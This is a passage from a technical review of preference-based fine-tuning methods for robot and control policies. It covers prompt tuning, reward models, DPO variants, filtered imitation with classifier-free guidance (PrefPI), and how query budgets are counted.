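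Surprisingly, the quality of the data behind the rankings hardly mattered. From an expert prompt, tuning did just as well when the ranking rewarded agreement with an almost untrained agent. One possible reason is that a Decision Transformer also conditions on the return-to-go. A prompt that specifies the target speed would then improve its predictions of bad actions as well as good ones, so poor recordings could still help to identify the task. Alternatively, the rankings may have contributed little, and the starting prompt may have largely determined the result. Hu and colleagues describe the learning curves as high from the early stages and rising steadily after that, which fits either explanation.

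Either way, someone with few queries should probably use the first to choose the starting prompt. They could watch one run from each of several quite different excerpts and pick the best before searching around it.

### Why few numbers help, and what they cannot express

When ZO-RankSGD tunes 180 numbers using a full ranking of 15 candidates, and the objective is linear, its step typically points about 75 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. Most of the step is random, but the random part averages out over the rounds. If the same ranking were used to tune all 600,000 weights, the step would be within about a quarter of a degree of perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent, so nearly all of the movement would be random.

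Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference between tuning a prompt and tuning the weights, because many weights hardly affect behaviour. Zhang and Ying tuned more than 4,000 weights with one comparison per update. A prompt still has practical advantages, since removing it restores the original policy exactly, and one network can serve many owners by storing 180 numbers for each.

Prompt tuning is limited because a prompt can only select among behaviours that the network learned to associate with prompts. The training tasks in Cheetah-vel differ only in speed, so changing the prompt mainly changes the speed. This can help an owner who wants a slower run, but there may be no prompt that produces a quieter gait. Likewise, if a robot's training tasks differ only in where the bowl should go, training does not link the prompt to the height of the path. The D4RL result is consistent with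 this limitation, but full fine-tuning on the same few samples did no better, so the shortage of data may explain the result equally well.

Longer prompts don't seem to help. Hu and colleagues tried prompts of two, five and ten steps, and on Ant-dir the tuned policies scored 422, 428 and 393. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), which prompts a Decision Transformer with trajectory fragments from its own algorithm to keep an agent safe, found no clear difference between fragments of three, five and ten steps. Joining five fragments together led to more safety violations.

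The prompt also stays the same throughout the run, even if the owner wants care near the jar and speed elsewhere. *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer* (2024) adds a second level of context, made from demonstration segments that guide the policy during the run. However, it needs many demonstrations, and someone would have to choose or tune the new level too.

### Choosing a prompt instead of moving it

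Xu and colleagues draw their prompts at random from demonstrations, so they are as likely to pick an uninformative excerpt as a good one. In *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits*, Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) search for the best excerpt without changing its numbers. They use a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and balances trying new options against repeating good ones. The options are segments of real demonstrations. For each position in the prompt, a small network predicts the return from placing a given segment there, and the algorithm updates these networks after every run.

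They compared this with ZO-RankSGD and with hill climbing, which adds noise to the prompt and keeps the change only if the return beats the best so far. Each method had 250 simulated runs per task. The table gives average returns with five-step prompts on tasks outside the training set.

| Method | Cheetah speed | Ant direction | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt | −64.8 ± 36.9 | 363.9 ± 105.4 | 502.8 ± 64.0 |
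| Full fine-tuning | −129.1 ± 65.9 | 306.3 ± 63.9 | 495.4 ± 57.9 |
| ZO-RankSGD | −59.9 ± 32.4 | 383.6 ± 193.4 | 503.6 ± 66.2 |
| Hill climbing | −53.8 ± 23.6 | 355.8 ± 135.2 | 560.9 ± 27.0 |
| Bandit (Thompson sampling) | −29.3 ± 21.3 | 466.1 ± 79.5 | 551.3 ± 34.5 |

Rank-based tuning improves slightly on the untuned prompt in every column, but with longer prompts on the ant task it scored lower than the untuned prompt (341 against 360). The spreads are very large. Full fine-tuning on the target task's data hurt performance here, which matches what Hu and colleagues saw with few samples.

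Tuning can also fail on a toy problem in which a point moves on a plane towards a hidden goal and the best possible return is 10. With a three-step prompt of 18 numbers, the untuned policy scored 0.0, the bandit 9.9 and ZO-RankSGD −0.6 ± 30.9. With four segments, and therefore 72 numbers, random excerpts already scored 8.3, and ZO-RankSGD lowered this to 3.1. Plots show that ZO-RankSGD moved the prompts towards the goal and sometimes past it, into regions where the network had never been given a prompt.

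In the shorter companion paper *Prompt-Tuning Bandits*, Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) suggest that the method damages good prompts by adding noise to all their segments at once. Their later analysis of the network's attention makes this plausible, because the policy can depend on a single informative segment, which the noise would also disturb. When a prompt contained one such segment, the policy scored 6.3 with the whole prompt, 5.9 with that segment alone and −34.1 with only the others.

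The budget of 250 runs was part of the problem for ZO-RankSGD, which ranked five prompts for each update and so made only 50 updates. The bandit updated after every run. In the companion paper, Rietz and colleagues gave ZO-RankSGD 250 updates, which took 1,250 runs. It then improved clearly, but still less efficiently than the bandit.

The comparison is also unequal because the bandit learned from the numerical return of each run, whereas ZO-RankSGD used only the order. An owner who can rank runs but not score them could not use this bandit unmodified. Hill climbing is a fairer comparison because checking whether a candidate is better than the best so far is a pairwise comparison. It beat ZO-RankSGD on two of the three tasks in the table, and by 5.8 to −0.6 on the toy problem with the short prompt.

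The size of the noise may explain some of this. Rietz and colleagues started both methods with a noise scale of 1.1 and reduced it to 0.1, in a toy world whose goals lie 0.9, 1.9 or 2.9 from the start. The initial noise can move a prompt from near one goal to near another. Hill climbing discards such a move if the score drops, but ZO-RankSGD includes it in the average.

Choosing among recorded excerpts works only if the set contains a good one. On one toy task, the better of two bandits reached 9.4 when a fifth of the demonstrations came from an expert, but only −3.8 when none did. *Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* (2024) instead trains a diffusion model to generate prompts from random noise, so the result depends less on any one starting excerpt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still lists prompt selection and unfamiliar tasks as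 frontier topics for this kind of policy.

### Tuning the noise or a task vector

Other policies also have small inputs that could be tuned. A diffusion policy that plans ten actions of seven numbers each starts from 70 random numbers, which a search could adjust while the network stays frozen. Tang and colleagues ran the closest test of this idea with human rankers, on an image generator. An image needs only one draw of noise, but a robot draws again for every new plan. Reusing one tuned draw for the whole run might reliably send the arm left around a block, but the same numbers could produce a different motion once the arm has moved. Like a prompt, the noise can only bring out behaviour that the policy already produces.

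Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, tune a vector z, a few hundred numbers long, that was built to represent goals. They first train networks on recorded behaviour without rewards. One network turns each state into a list of features. Each z defines a reward, which is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the matching number in z. The policy takes z as an extra input and learns to act well for that reward.

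Suppose there were only two features, the bowl's height and its speed, and that they averaged (0.9, 0.2) over run 1 and (0.3, 0.6) over run 4. If the owner prefers run 1, training pushes z in the direction of the difference, (0.6, −0.4), and the frozen policy then carries the bowl higher and more slowly. In the basic form of the method, the probability that the owner prefers run 1 is

P(1 ≻ 4) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z · (0.6, −0.4))),

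which is the Bradley-Terry model with z · (average features) as the utility. Fitting z to a set of answers is therefore logistic regression. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no inferior local optimum to get stuck in, so the starting point doesn't matter as it does for a prompt. And because the features connect the answers to z directly, the search needs no random perturbations and no new runs.

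Yang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 pairs of stored segments, which a scripted oracle compared by their true returns. They tuned z alone in one version, and in another tuned z while retraining the networks on the preferences and the recorded data. The table shows averages over four tasks in each simulated domain, on a scale up to 1,000. OPRL is an earlier method that fits a reward model first and may choose its own queries.

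| Domain | z alone, frozen networks | z and networks | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 622 | 276 |
| Walker | 533 | 763 | 254 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 | 631 |
| PointMass | 69 | 571 | 338 |

Tuning the vector alone did better than OPRL in the three domains with walking robots, but it almost completely failed in PointMass, where a point must navigate a maze of four rooms. Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness to pretraining, which trains the networks on vectors drawn from a general distribution. The vector that best fits one person's preferences may lie far from the features of any recorded behaviour, and the policy may then act badly on it. In a regression test, the frozen features could reproduce the true rewards in every domain with very small errors, so z could apparently describe the goals. This evidence is weaker for PointMass, because its reward is nearly always zero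 and therefore easy to fit with a small average error.

Retraining the networks raised the average in all four domains, by 184 to 502 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra training on a single task rather than from the preferences. Yang and colleagues also used human labels for pressing a button with a robot arm and turning a pen in a robot hand, but only when retraining the networks.

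## Learning a reward model, or retraining on preferred behaviour

A prompt, a noise vector or a goal vector can only bring out behaviour that the frozen policy already produces. To get anything else, engineers have to change the policy's weights. A large robot model has billions of weights, too many to tune with random perturbations and a few hundred rankings. Backpropagation can adjust them all at once, but it needs a differentiable objective. Engineers can get one by fitting a reward model to the rankings or by writing the preferences into the policy's loss. They can also train the policy to imitate the runs that the ranker liked, which needs only the loss from pretraining.

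### The reward-model loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at the same time. The policy practised in a simulator or an Atari game, using reinforcement learning to maximise the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice and picked the better one, or answered that they were equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model learned to predict these answers. As the policy changed, it produced new clips for the person to compare.

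The reward model assigns a number to each step of a clip. The Bradley-Terry model takes the sum over each clip as its utility and gives a probability P for the choice the person made. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the sum of −log P over all comparisons. If the preferred clip's total is 1 higher than the other's, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 lower, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The gradient raises the preferred total and lowers the other in proportion to 1 − P, so wrong predictions change the model most. Christiano and colleagues also averaged three reward models fitted to different samples of the answers, and assumed that one answer in ten is random because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

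The reward model saves human time by supplying the reward that the policy needs at every step. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, but the person judged less than 1% of that practice. With 700 answers from a scripted oracle, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robot tasks. Human answers, mostly from contractors, ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged ant, where they worked better. The researchers themselves taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

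Practice takes almost no time or effort in a simulator, unlike on a physical arm. These policies also started from random weights, so they had no existing skill to lose.

### Reinforcement learning on a pretrained diffusion policy

Chen and colleagues' FDPP goes through the loop once, starting from a pretrained diffusion policy. One of its tests is Push-T, a simulated task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The new preference was to keep the tool out of one part of the workspace. The researchers ran the pretrained policy and had a human annotator label 1,024 pairs of single states drawn from its runs. The resulting reward model penalised the forbidden area and favoured the other side. The reward model's values stayed near zero in places the policy had never visited.

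The usual reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the probability of each action, but the probability of a diffusion policy's final action is hard to compute. FDPP therefore treats every denoising step as an action. Each step draws from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network, so its probability is easy to compute. The reward comes after the last step, and the PPO algorithm then makes the steps that led to a high reward more likely.

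The learned reward contains nothing about the T-shaped block, so a policy that simply maximised it could park the tool on the favoured side and stay there. FDPP therefore maximises

expected reward − β × KL(tuned policy ‖ pretrained policy).

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. It is hard to compute exactly for a diffusion policy, so FDPP penalises an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at the denoising steps. In Push-T, a large penalty left the policy almost unchanged. With a small penalty, the policy followed the reward model closely, but its success at pushing the block dropped sharply.

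| Preference | Before | After | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: avoid the area | 0% of runs | 100% of runs | 98% | 90% |
| Stacking: centre the blocks | 3.91 cm apart | 0.94 cm apart | 88% | 92% |
| Stacking: align the blocks | 33.0° off | 21.2° off | 88% | 96% |

(The text of the paper describes the Push-T percentages as runs that entered the area, which must be a slip for runs that avoided it.)

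Avoiding the area doubled the average length of a Push-T run, from 58 to 120 steps, because the tool has to go around it. In stacking, the preference also helps with the task, since a centred block is less likely to fall off, and success rose. All three preferences can be judged from a single state. An owner who wants quicker or smoother movement would have to compare longer segments, which FDPP allows but Chen and colleagues did not test.

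### Removing the reward model

The KL penalty has a second use, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out for language models. Their method, DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a closed form. For a run A,

π*(A) = π_ref(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z,

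where π_ref is the pretrained policy, r is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the pretrained policy carries the bowl low in 90% of its runs and high in 10%, a high run has reward 2, a low run has reward 0, and β is 1. The two weights are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 7.39, so the best policy carries the bowl high in 45% of its runs.

Solving the equation for the reward gives

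r(A) = β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible run, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for any two runs from the same starting situation, so it cancels. In the example, log(0.45/0.10) − log(0.55/0.90) is 2, the difference in reward. The loss for a preferred run A and a rejected run B is therefore

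−log σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the cross-entropy from the reward-model loop, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model. Each training step makes A more likely and B less likely, and the step is larger when the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order.

The probability of a robot's run also depends on the environment, but the environment contributes the same factor under π and π_ref, so it cancels from their ratio too. The closed form is exact for whole runs only if the same actions always have the same result, because a policy can't change the odds of an action's possible outcomes.

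The formula also limits what a single round can achieve, because it multiplies the pretrained policy's probabilities. With the same rewards and β, a path the policy takes once in a million runs would become about seven times as common, which is still too rare to see.

### Diffusion and flow policies need a substitute for probability

A language model computes the probability of each word as it writes, but a diffusion policy reaches an action through a chain of noisy intermediate versions, and the action's probability depends on every chain that could have led to it. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the usual method for handling this, Diffusion-DPO. It uses an inequality to replace the loss on whole chains with a bound made of single denoising steps, and estimates each step's log-probability from the ordinary denoising error.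 For flow policies, computing an exact probability requires solving a differential equation and adding up a computationally intensive correction term along the way. According to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), this is too slow for online tuning.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, use the same kind of substitute for flow-based vision-language-action models. Let ℓ(a) be the network's average squared error when it predicts the velocity that carries noise to action a. A low error suggests that the policy is likely to produce the action. The reward implied by the policy is then

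r(a) = (β/2) × (ℓ_ref(a) − ℓ(a)),

which is positive if the tuned network has become better at producing a than the reference network.

DPO constrains only the difference between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected actions. If tuning raises the error on the preferred action by 1 and on the rejected action by 5, the loss falls, although the network gets worse at both. The policy may then produce a third action that nobody has judged. This happened when Wu and colleagues applied plain DPO to a two-armed robot that packs cosmetics. The implied reward of the preferred actions fell to the order of −100, and the robot rarely succeeded.

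FlowPRO adds a term for each action, −½(log σ(r) + log σ(−r)), which is smallest at r = 0 and grows in both directions, so neither action's reward can diverge. It also adds an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred actions. The table gives success rates after one round with 40 pairs. In the unfamiliar condition, the objects start in places that the pretraining data did not cover.

| Loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
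|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and the added term | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

Imitating the preferred actions and ignoring the rejected ones worked better than combining imitation with DPO. The rejected actions helped only with the added term, and mostly in unfamiliar positions.

The preference pairs in these experiments came from operators' corrections, not rankings. When the robot was about to fail, an operator stopped it, rewound it to a moment before the mistake, put the objects back and steered the arms through the correct movement. The robot's attempt became the rejected half of the pair and the correction became the preferred half. Each pair therefore includes a demonstration, which contains much more information than a ranking but requires someone who can do the task. After three rounds, with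 90 to 161 pairs per task, success rates across four tasks and two base models were 92% to 99%. A control that only imitated the corrections, with the same mixing of old and new data, reached 85% to 93%. Training with the full loss gave success rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than this control in each case.

Wu and colleagues call FlowPRO offline because each round trains on a fixed batch. Across rounds it is closer to online tuning, since the updated policy makes new mistakes, which the operator corrects.

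### Pairing recorded actions with the policy's own

DPO needs two actions for the same state. Wu and colleagues get them by rewinding the robot. Existing recordings rarely supply such a pair, because two recordings rarely pass through exactly the same state. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each recorded action with one sampled from the policy during training. In a safe recording, the recorded action counts as preferred and the policy's action as rejected. In an unsafe recording, the policy's action counts as preferred. The method also includes an imitation loss on the safe recordings. It is strictly offline because it requires no new runs.

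The preferences came from a program that compared each recording's total cost with a known threshold. For each task, it supplied 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones. The assumption behind the pairs is often false, because the policy's own action may well be the safer of the two. On a simulated runner, Verma and colleagues counted about 70% of the labels as contradictory early in training and 62% later. On a walker, the share fell from 54% to 38%. The imitation loss keeps this noise from ruining the policy. Without it, returns collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

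Over 12 simulated tasks, the average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is the limit, and the tuned policy stayed within the limit on 11 of them. The average reward also fell, from 0.87 to 0.65, and on one task it fell from 0.95 to 0.41, although Verma and colleagues describe the policy as keeping its original performance. The ant did keep its reward, scoring 0.93 before and after. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since several tasks both reward and limit speed.

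### Filtered imitation and guidance

FlowPRO and PREFINE both rely heavily on imitating good behaviour, so the rejected runs may not be needed. Filtered imitation discards them. The policy runs several times, the ranker picks the best runs, the policy trains on those with its original loss, and the cycle repeats. This works for any policy that can learn by imitation, and needs no reward model and no substitute for probability. However, the policy trains only on runs it has already produced.

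PrefPI, from Rho and colleagues, adds extrapolation. In each round, the policy runs N times and the ranker picks the best m without ordering them. One branch of the policy then trains on the preferred runs and another on all the successful runs so far. With the vision-language-action model π0.5, a single network serves as both branches, and an extra marker before the written instruction selects the preferred branch. Training adjusts about 467 million weights, or 13.7% of the model.

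When the policy acts, it combines the branches by classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At every denoising step, it uses the velocity

v = v_all + w × (v_preferred − v_all).

With w = 0, the policy behaves like the branch trained on all successes, and with w = 1 it behaves like the preferred branch, which amounts to filtered imitation. A larger w goes past the preferred branch in the same direction. If the upward velocity is 10 in the all-successes branch and 12 in the preferred branch, then w = 5, the value used for π0.5, gives 20. The guided policy produces the runs for the next round, so the ranker then selects from behaviour that has already shifted.

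### Why picking the best few is enough

Under ideal conditions, selecting the best runs pushes the policy towards higher utility. Let U be the ranker's hidden utility, and let F(u) be the share of the current policy's runs with utility u or less. A run with utility u is among the best m of N if at most m − 1 of the other N − 1 runs beat it, and each of them does so with probability 1 − F(u). The chance of selection is therefore

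g(u) = Σⱼ C(N−1, j) × (1 − F(u))ʲ × F(u)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to m − 1,

where C(N−1, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs beat it. For the best two of five bowl runs, this is F⁴ + 4(1 − F)F³. A run at the 20th percentile has a 3% chance of selection, the median run 31%, and a run at the 90th percentile 95%. Raising a run's utility can only reduce the number of runs that beat it, so g never falls as u rises. Selection thus preserves the order of the utilities, although the ranker gives no numbers.

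By Bayes' rule, the selected runs have the distribution

p⁺(τ) = p(τ) × g(U(τ)) × N/m,

where p is the distribution of the current policy's runs. Ideal guidance multiplies p by the ratio p⁺/p raised to the power w, so the guided distribution p_w is proportional to p × gʷ. Its logarithm is log p + w log g, minus a normalising term. Differentiating the expected utility with respect to w gives

d/dw E[U] = Cov(U, log g(U)),

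with the expectation and the covariance taken over the guided runs. U and log g(U) rise together, so their covariance cannot be negative, and more guidance cannot lower the expected utility.

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) had already proved that reweighting a policy by a non-negative, increasing function of advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) cannot make it worse. They used learned values or known goals to decide which actions were good. Rho and colleagues show that a ranker's selection can supply a suitable function.

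In the simplest case, the ranker picks the better of two runs. Then g equals F, and the average guided run falls at the (w + 1)/(w + 2) quantile of the original distribution. That is the 50th percentile with no guidance, the 67th at w = 1 and the 86th at w = 5. Guidance can never take it past the 100th percentile, so the theorem explains how the policy comes to favour its own best runs, but not how it could carry a bowl higher than it ever has. For that, the network has to generalise, producing sensible actions that are in neither branch's training data.

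### Where PrefPI departs from the ideal case

Guidance does not produce the distribution p × gʷ, as Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove for two standard diffusion samplers in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. Guidance combines the two branches correctly at each individual noise level. But *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that multiplying two noised distributions is different from adding noise to their product, so the result is biased.

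*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for simple mixtures of distributions, stronger guidance pushes samples towards the edge of the conditional distribution. If the network has any error, strong enough guidance pushes them outside it. This distorts images, and it could make a robot follow a higher path than any in the data or drop a bowl. The network error that makes the theorem fail may partly explain both why PrefPI can reach new behaviour and why success falls.

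Frans and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the ideal account is incomplete. The strength of guidance mattered in practice, although in theory it should not have, because their criterion was binary and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged.

PrefPI departs from its own derivation in other ways. The derivation concerns whole runs, but the policy applies guidance separately to each plan of ten actions. The theorem assumes runs from the current policy only, but the general branch trains on successes from every round. Rho and colleagues do this to keep the behaviour varied, and rely on experiments to justify it. The preferred branch trains on the last 40 selected episodes, which span several rounds, so it includes runs selected when the competing runs were weaker. Only successful runs enter the ranking, so someone or something must also judge whether each run succeeded.

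### Higher, faster and farther

Rho and colleagues tested PrefPI on a real arm that picks up a cube and places it on a plate. The π0.5 model could not do this without further training, so they first tuned it on 100 demonstrations. With a preference for high paths, three rounds of 50 runs raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. Three more rounds added only 0.6 cm. With a preference for speed, five rounds of 30 runs cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. A preference for throwing the cube farther increased the distance about 4.5 times. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds for all three preferences.

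In simulation, three tasks became 25% to 38% faster within 400 runs. The bowl's maximum height rose by 65% within 320 runs, and the arm pushed a plate about twice as far in the preferred direction within 200 runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Rho and colleagues report a larger increase in height, from about 15 cm to 37 cm, but don't state the number of runs.

Success in simulation mostly stayed above 90% in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total shift. Pushing the shift further lowered success by 20% to 30%. An owner could stop halfway, or keep the policy from an earlier round if the latest one starts dropping bowls.

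All these preferences can be measured, so the tests do not show whether PrefPI can follow one that is hard to measure. A program did the ranking in simulation, but Rho and colleagues do not specify whether a person or a measurement ranked the runs on the real arm.

### PrefPI against other methods

Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with four other methods on simulated tasks. Every method started from the same diffusion policy, received labels for the same number of runs in each round, and got fresh labels as its policy changed. The results are averages over five seeds.

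The other methods were filtered imitation, DPO, FDPP and DSRL. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced DSRL, which leaves the diffusion network unchanged and trains a small second policy to choose the network's starting noise for each plan. DSRL and FDPP both used reward models, which Rho and colleagues refitted in every round. Plain DPO was unstable here too, because it increased the error on rejected runs without improving the preferred ones. Rho and colleagues limited how much increasing that error could lower the loss, which made DPO much more stable.

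Three tasks called for behaviour far from that of the initial policy:

- In CanDropPos, the arm should put a can down as far as possible in one direction.
- In CanSpeed, it should finish moving the can as quickly as possible.
- In LiftDetour, it should take a wide detour on its way to an object.

PrefPI produced the largest shift in CanDropPos and CanSpeed. DPO had a smaller but measurable effect, while filtered imitation and DSRL had little effect. The weak results of the last two methods fit their designs, since filtered imitation repeats runs the policy has already produced and DSRL can only choose among actions that the frozen network generates.

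In LiftDetour, FDPP produced a larger detour than PrefPI and succeeded more often. PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%, which Rho and colleagues link to how little the initial policy's runs varied. But FDPP did worse than PrefPI in the other two tasks and made no meaningful progress in CanSpeed.

FDPP's reinforcement learning also needs practice runs beyond the labelled ones. In each round, after fitting the reward model to 50 labelled runs, it collected another 50 from the current policy. It therefore used about twice as many runs in total as PrefPI for the same ranking effort. The extra runs hardly matter in a simulator, but on a physical arm somebody has to put the object back after each one. How PrefPI would do in LiftDetour with as many total runs as FDPP is unknown.

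In a second set of tests, Rho and colleagues stopped pretraining early so that the policies succeeded about half the time. The preference was for success over failure on three tasks, Lift, Can and Square. PrefPI raised success on all three within five rounds, but filtered imitation did slightly better on Lift and Can. The policies already produced plenty of successful runs, so extrapolating beyond them was unnecessary. FDPP did much worse, possibly because 50 labelled runs per round are too few to fit an accurate reward model.

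If the desired behaviour already appears regularly among the robot's runs, filtered imitation is the sensible first choice, since it is simpler and did about as well. Guidance is worth its added risk when even the best runs fall well short of what the owner wants. FDPP's win in LiftDetour suggests a reward model can still be better when the initial runs are nearly identical and extra practice is easy to get, though this is a single task.

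## How to count queries

Whether PrefPI and FDPP had equal budgets in those tests depends on the unit. Both got labels for the same number of runs, but FDPP ran the policy about twice as often. Papers on preference tuning state their budgets in at least six units:

- An oracle call is one answer from the ranker, however long the answer is.
- Trajectories viewed are the runs or segments that the ranker has to watch.
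- Implied pairs are all the statements of the form "A is better than B" that follow from the answers.
- Bits measure information. An answer that could have come out in n ways carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice between two runs carries at most one.
- Human minutes cover watching, deciding and replaying.
- Environment steps are the actions the agent takes, whether or not anybody watches.

A budget of 100 oracle calls could mean 100 pairwise comparisons or 100 full rankings of 15 trajectories each. The rankings involve 7.5 times as many trajectories, provide up to 40 times as many bits of information, and imply 105 times as many pairwise comparisons.

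### Pairs and bits in one answer

An (m,k) ranking has m × (m − 1) × … × (m − k + 1) possible answers. The answer (1, 3, 2) about the five bowl runs is one of 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, so it carries at most 5.9 bits of information. A full ranking of 15 runs has 15! possible answers, or about 1.3 trillion. PrefPI's ranker picks the best runs without ordering them, and there are about 63 billion ways to pick 16 runs out of 40.

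| Answer | Runs viewed | Implied pairs | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best 3 of 5, in order | 5 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Best 1 of 100 | 100 | 99 | 6.6 |
| All 10 in order | 10 | 45 | 21.8 |
| Best 16 of 40, unordered | 40 | 384 | 35.9 |
| All 15 in order | 15 | 105 | 40.3 |

Picking the best of 100 gives more than twice as many pairwise comparisons as ranking ten, but less than a third as many bits. Bits are the better guide here, because ranking ten also gave ZO-RankSGD the better direction. Choosing 16 of 40 gives nearly four times as many pairwise comparisons as ranking 15, but slightly fewer bits.

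Counting implied pairs overstates the evidence because most of them follow from the others. If the owner prefers run 1 to run 3 and run 3 to run 2, then a preference for run 1 over run 2 follows. In a full ranking of 15 runs, the 14 comparisons between neighbours determine all 105 pairs. An owner who answered only pairwise questions might need 41 or more to sort the 15 runs, so the ranking gives about as much information as 41 well-chosen comparisons.

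The pairs also aren't independent. If the bowl happened to start closer to the stove in run 1, that affects all 14 pairs containing run 1. An algorithm that treats these pairs as independent will overestimate the evidence that run 1's policy is good.

The bit counts are also upper limits, which an answer reaches only if every outcome was equally likely beforehand and the ranker makes no mistakes. If a ranker picks the better of two runs with probability 0.73, the comparison carries only about 0.16 bits. Ranking two mediocre runs can also provide as much information as ranking a run that clears the jar against one that hits it, even though the second comparison matters more to the owner.

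### Building rankings out of comparisons

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, a method designed to produce as many implied pairs as possible. LiRE keeps a ranked list of stored segments. To add a new segment, it has the ranker compare that segment with one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on until the new segment has a place. Segments that the ranker calls equal share a place. Every pair in the list then becomes a training example for a reward model.

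Choi and colleagues measure feedback efficiency, the number of training pairs divided by the number of answers. The ratio comes from SeqRank, an earlier method that compares each new segment with one it has already collected. Comparing unrelated pairs gives a ratio of 1. Ranking a list of M segments takes on the order of M log M answers and yields M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the ratio grows with the length of the list. With 500 answers spread over five lists, LiRE produced about 5,700 training pairs, a ratio of 11.33, while SeqRank's ratio was 2.20.

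The drawback is that LiRE's 500 answers covered only about 237 different segments, whereas 500 unrelated comparisons would cover 1,000. The ranker watches about the same amount either way, since each comparison shows two segments.

With or without lists, the ranker answers 500 questions, each with three possible answers (better, worse or equal), so the answers can carry at most 500 × log₂ 3, or 792 bits. A ratio of 11.33 therefore doesn't mean eleven times as much evidence, but the additional pairs did make training much more effective. Choi and colleagues kept the total at 500 answers and varied how many went into each list. A program that read the true reward gave the answers. The table shows success rates for two simulated robot tasks.

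| Answers per list | Pressing a button from above | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated pairs) | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| 500 (a single list) | 77.7% | 99.3% |

Choi and colleagues explain that lists convey how strongly the ranker prefers one segment to another. A reward model trained only on "A beats B" can fit that label with a tiny difference in reward. If the list also places C and D between them, their rewards must fall between those of A and B, which pushes A and B further apart.

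One wrong answer at the middle of a list of 47 segments puts the new segment in the wrong half and can make more than 20 pairs wrong. Still, when the program gave random wrong answers up to 30% of the time, LiRE's success rate fell less than that of training on unrelated pairs. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% wrong answers did better than training on unrelated pairs with no wrong answers.

Feedback efficiency also depends on what counts as an answer. A ranking of 15 runs orders 105 pairs. LiRE's procedure can produce that ranking with at most 45 comparisons, which gives at least 2.3 pairs per comparison. ZO-RankSGD gets it from one oracle call, which gives 105 pairs per call, although a person who sorts the 15 runs has to make much the same judgements.

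### A million comparisons of ten thousand runs

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses far more comparisons than this. Its algorithm, SPO, has no reward model. The oracle compares each new run with the most recent runs, which are kept in a queue, and the new run's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards.

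The number of oracle calls is the number of runs times the length of the queue. In the tests where a program preferred whichever run had the higher true return, SPO made a million calls with a queue of 100 runs, which implies about 10,000 runs in total. A competing method that kept refitting a reward model made 2.5 million calls, but the two methods probably used about the same number of environment steps. The competing method's settings imply about 10 million policy updates, and 10,000 SPO runs of the usual 1,000 steps also make 10 million steps.

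At about 900 comparisons an hour, the pace of Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, a person would need about 1,100 hours to answer a million queries. Swamy and colleagues focused on cases where answers are easy to get and did not try to reduce the number of queries.

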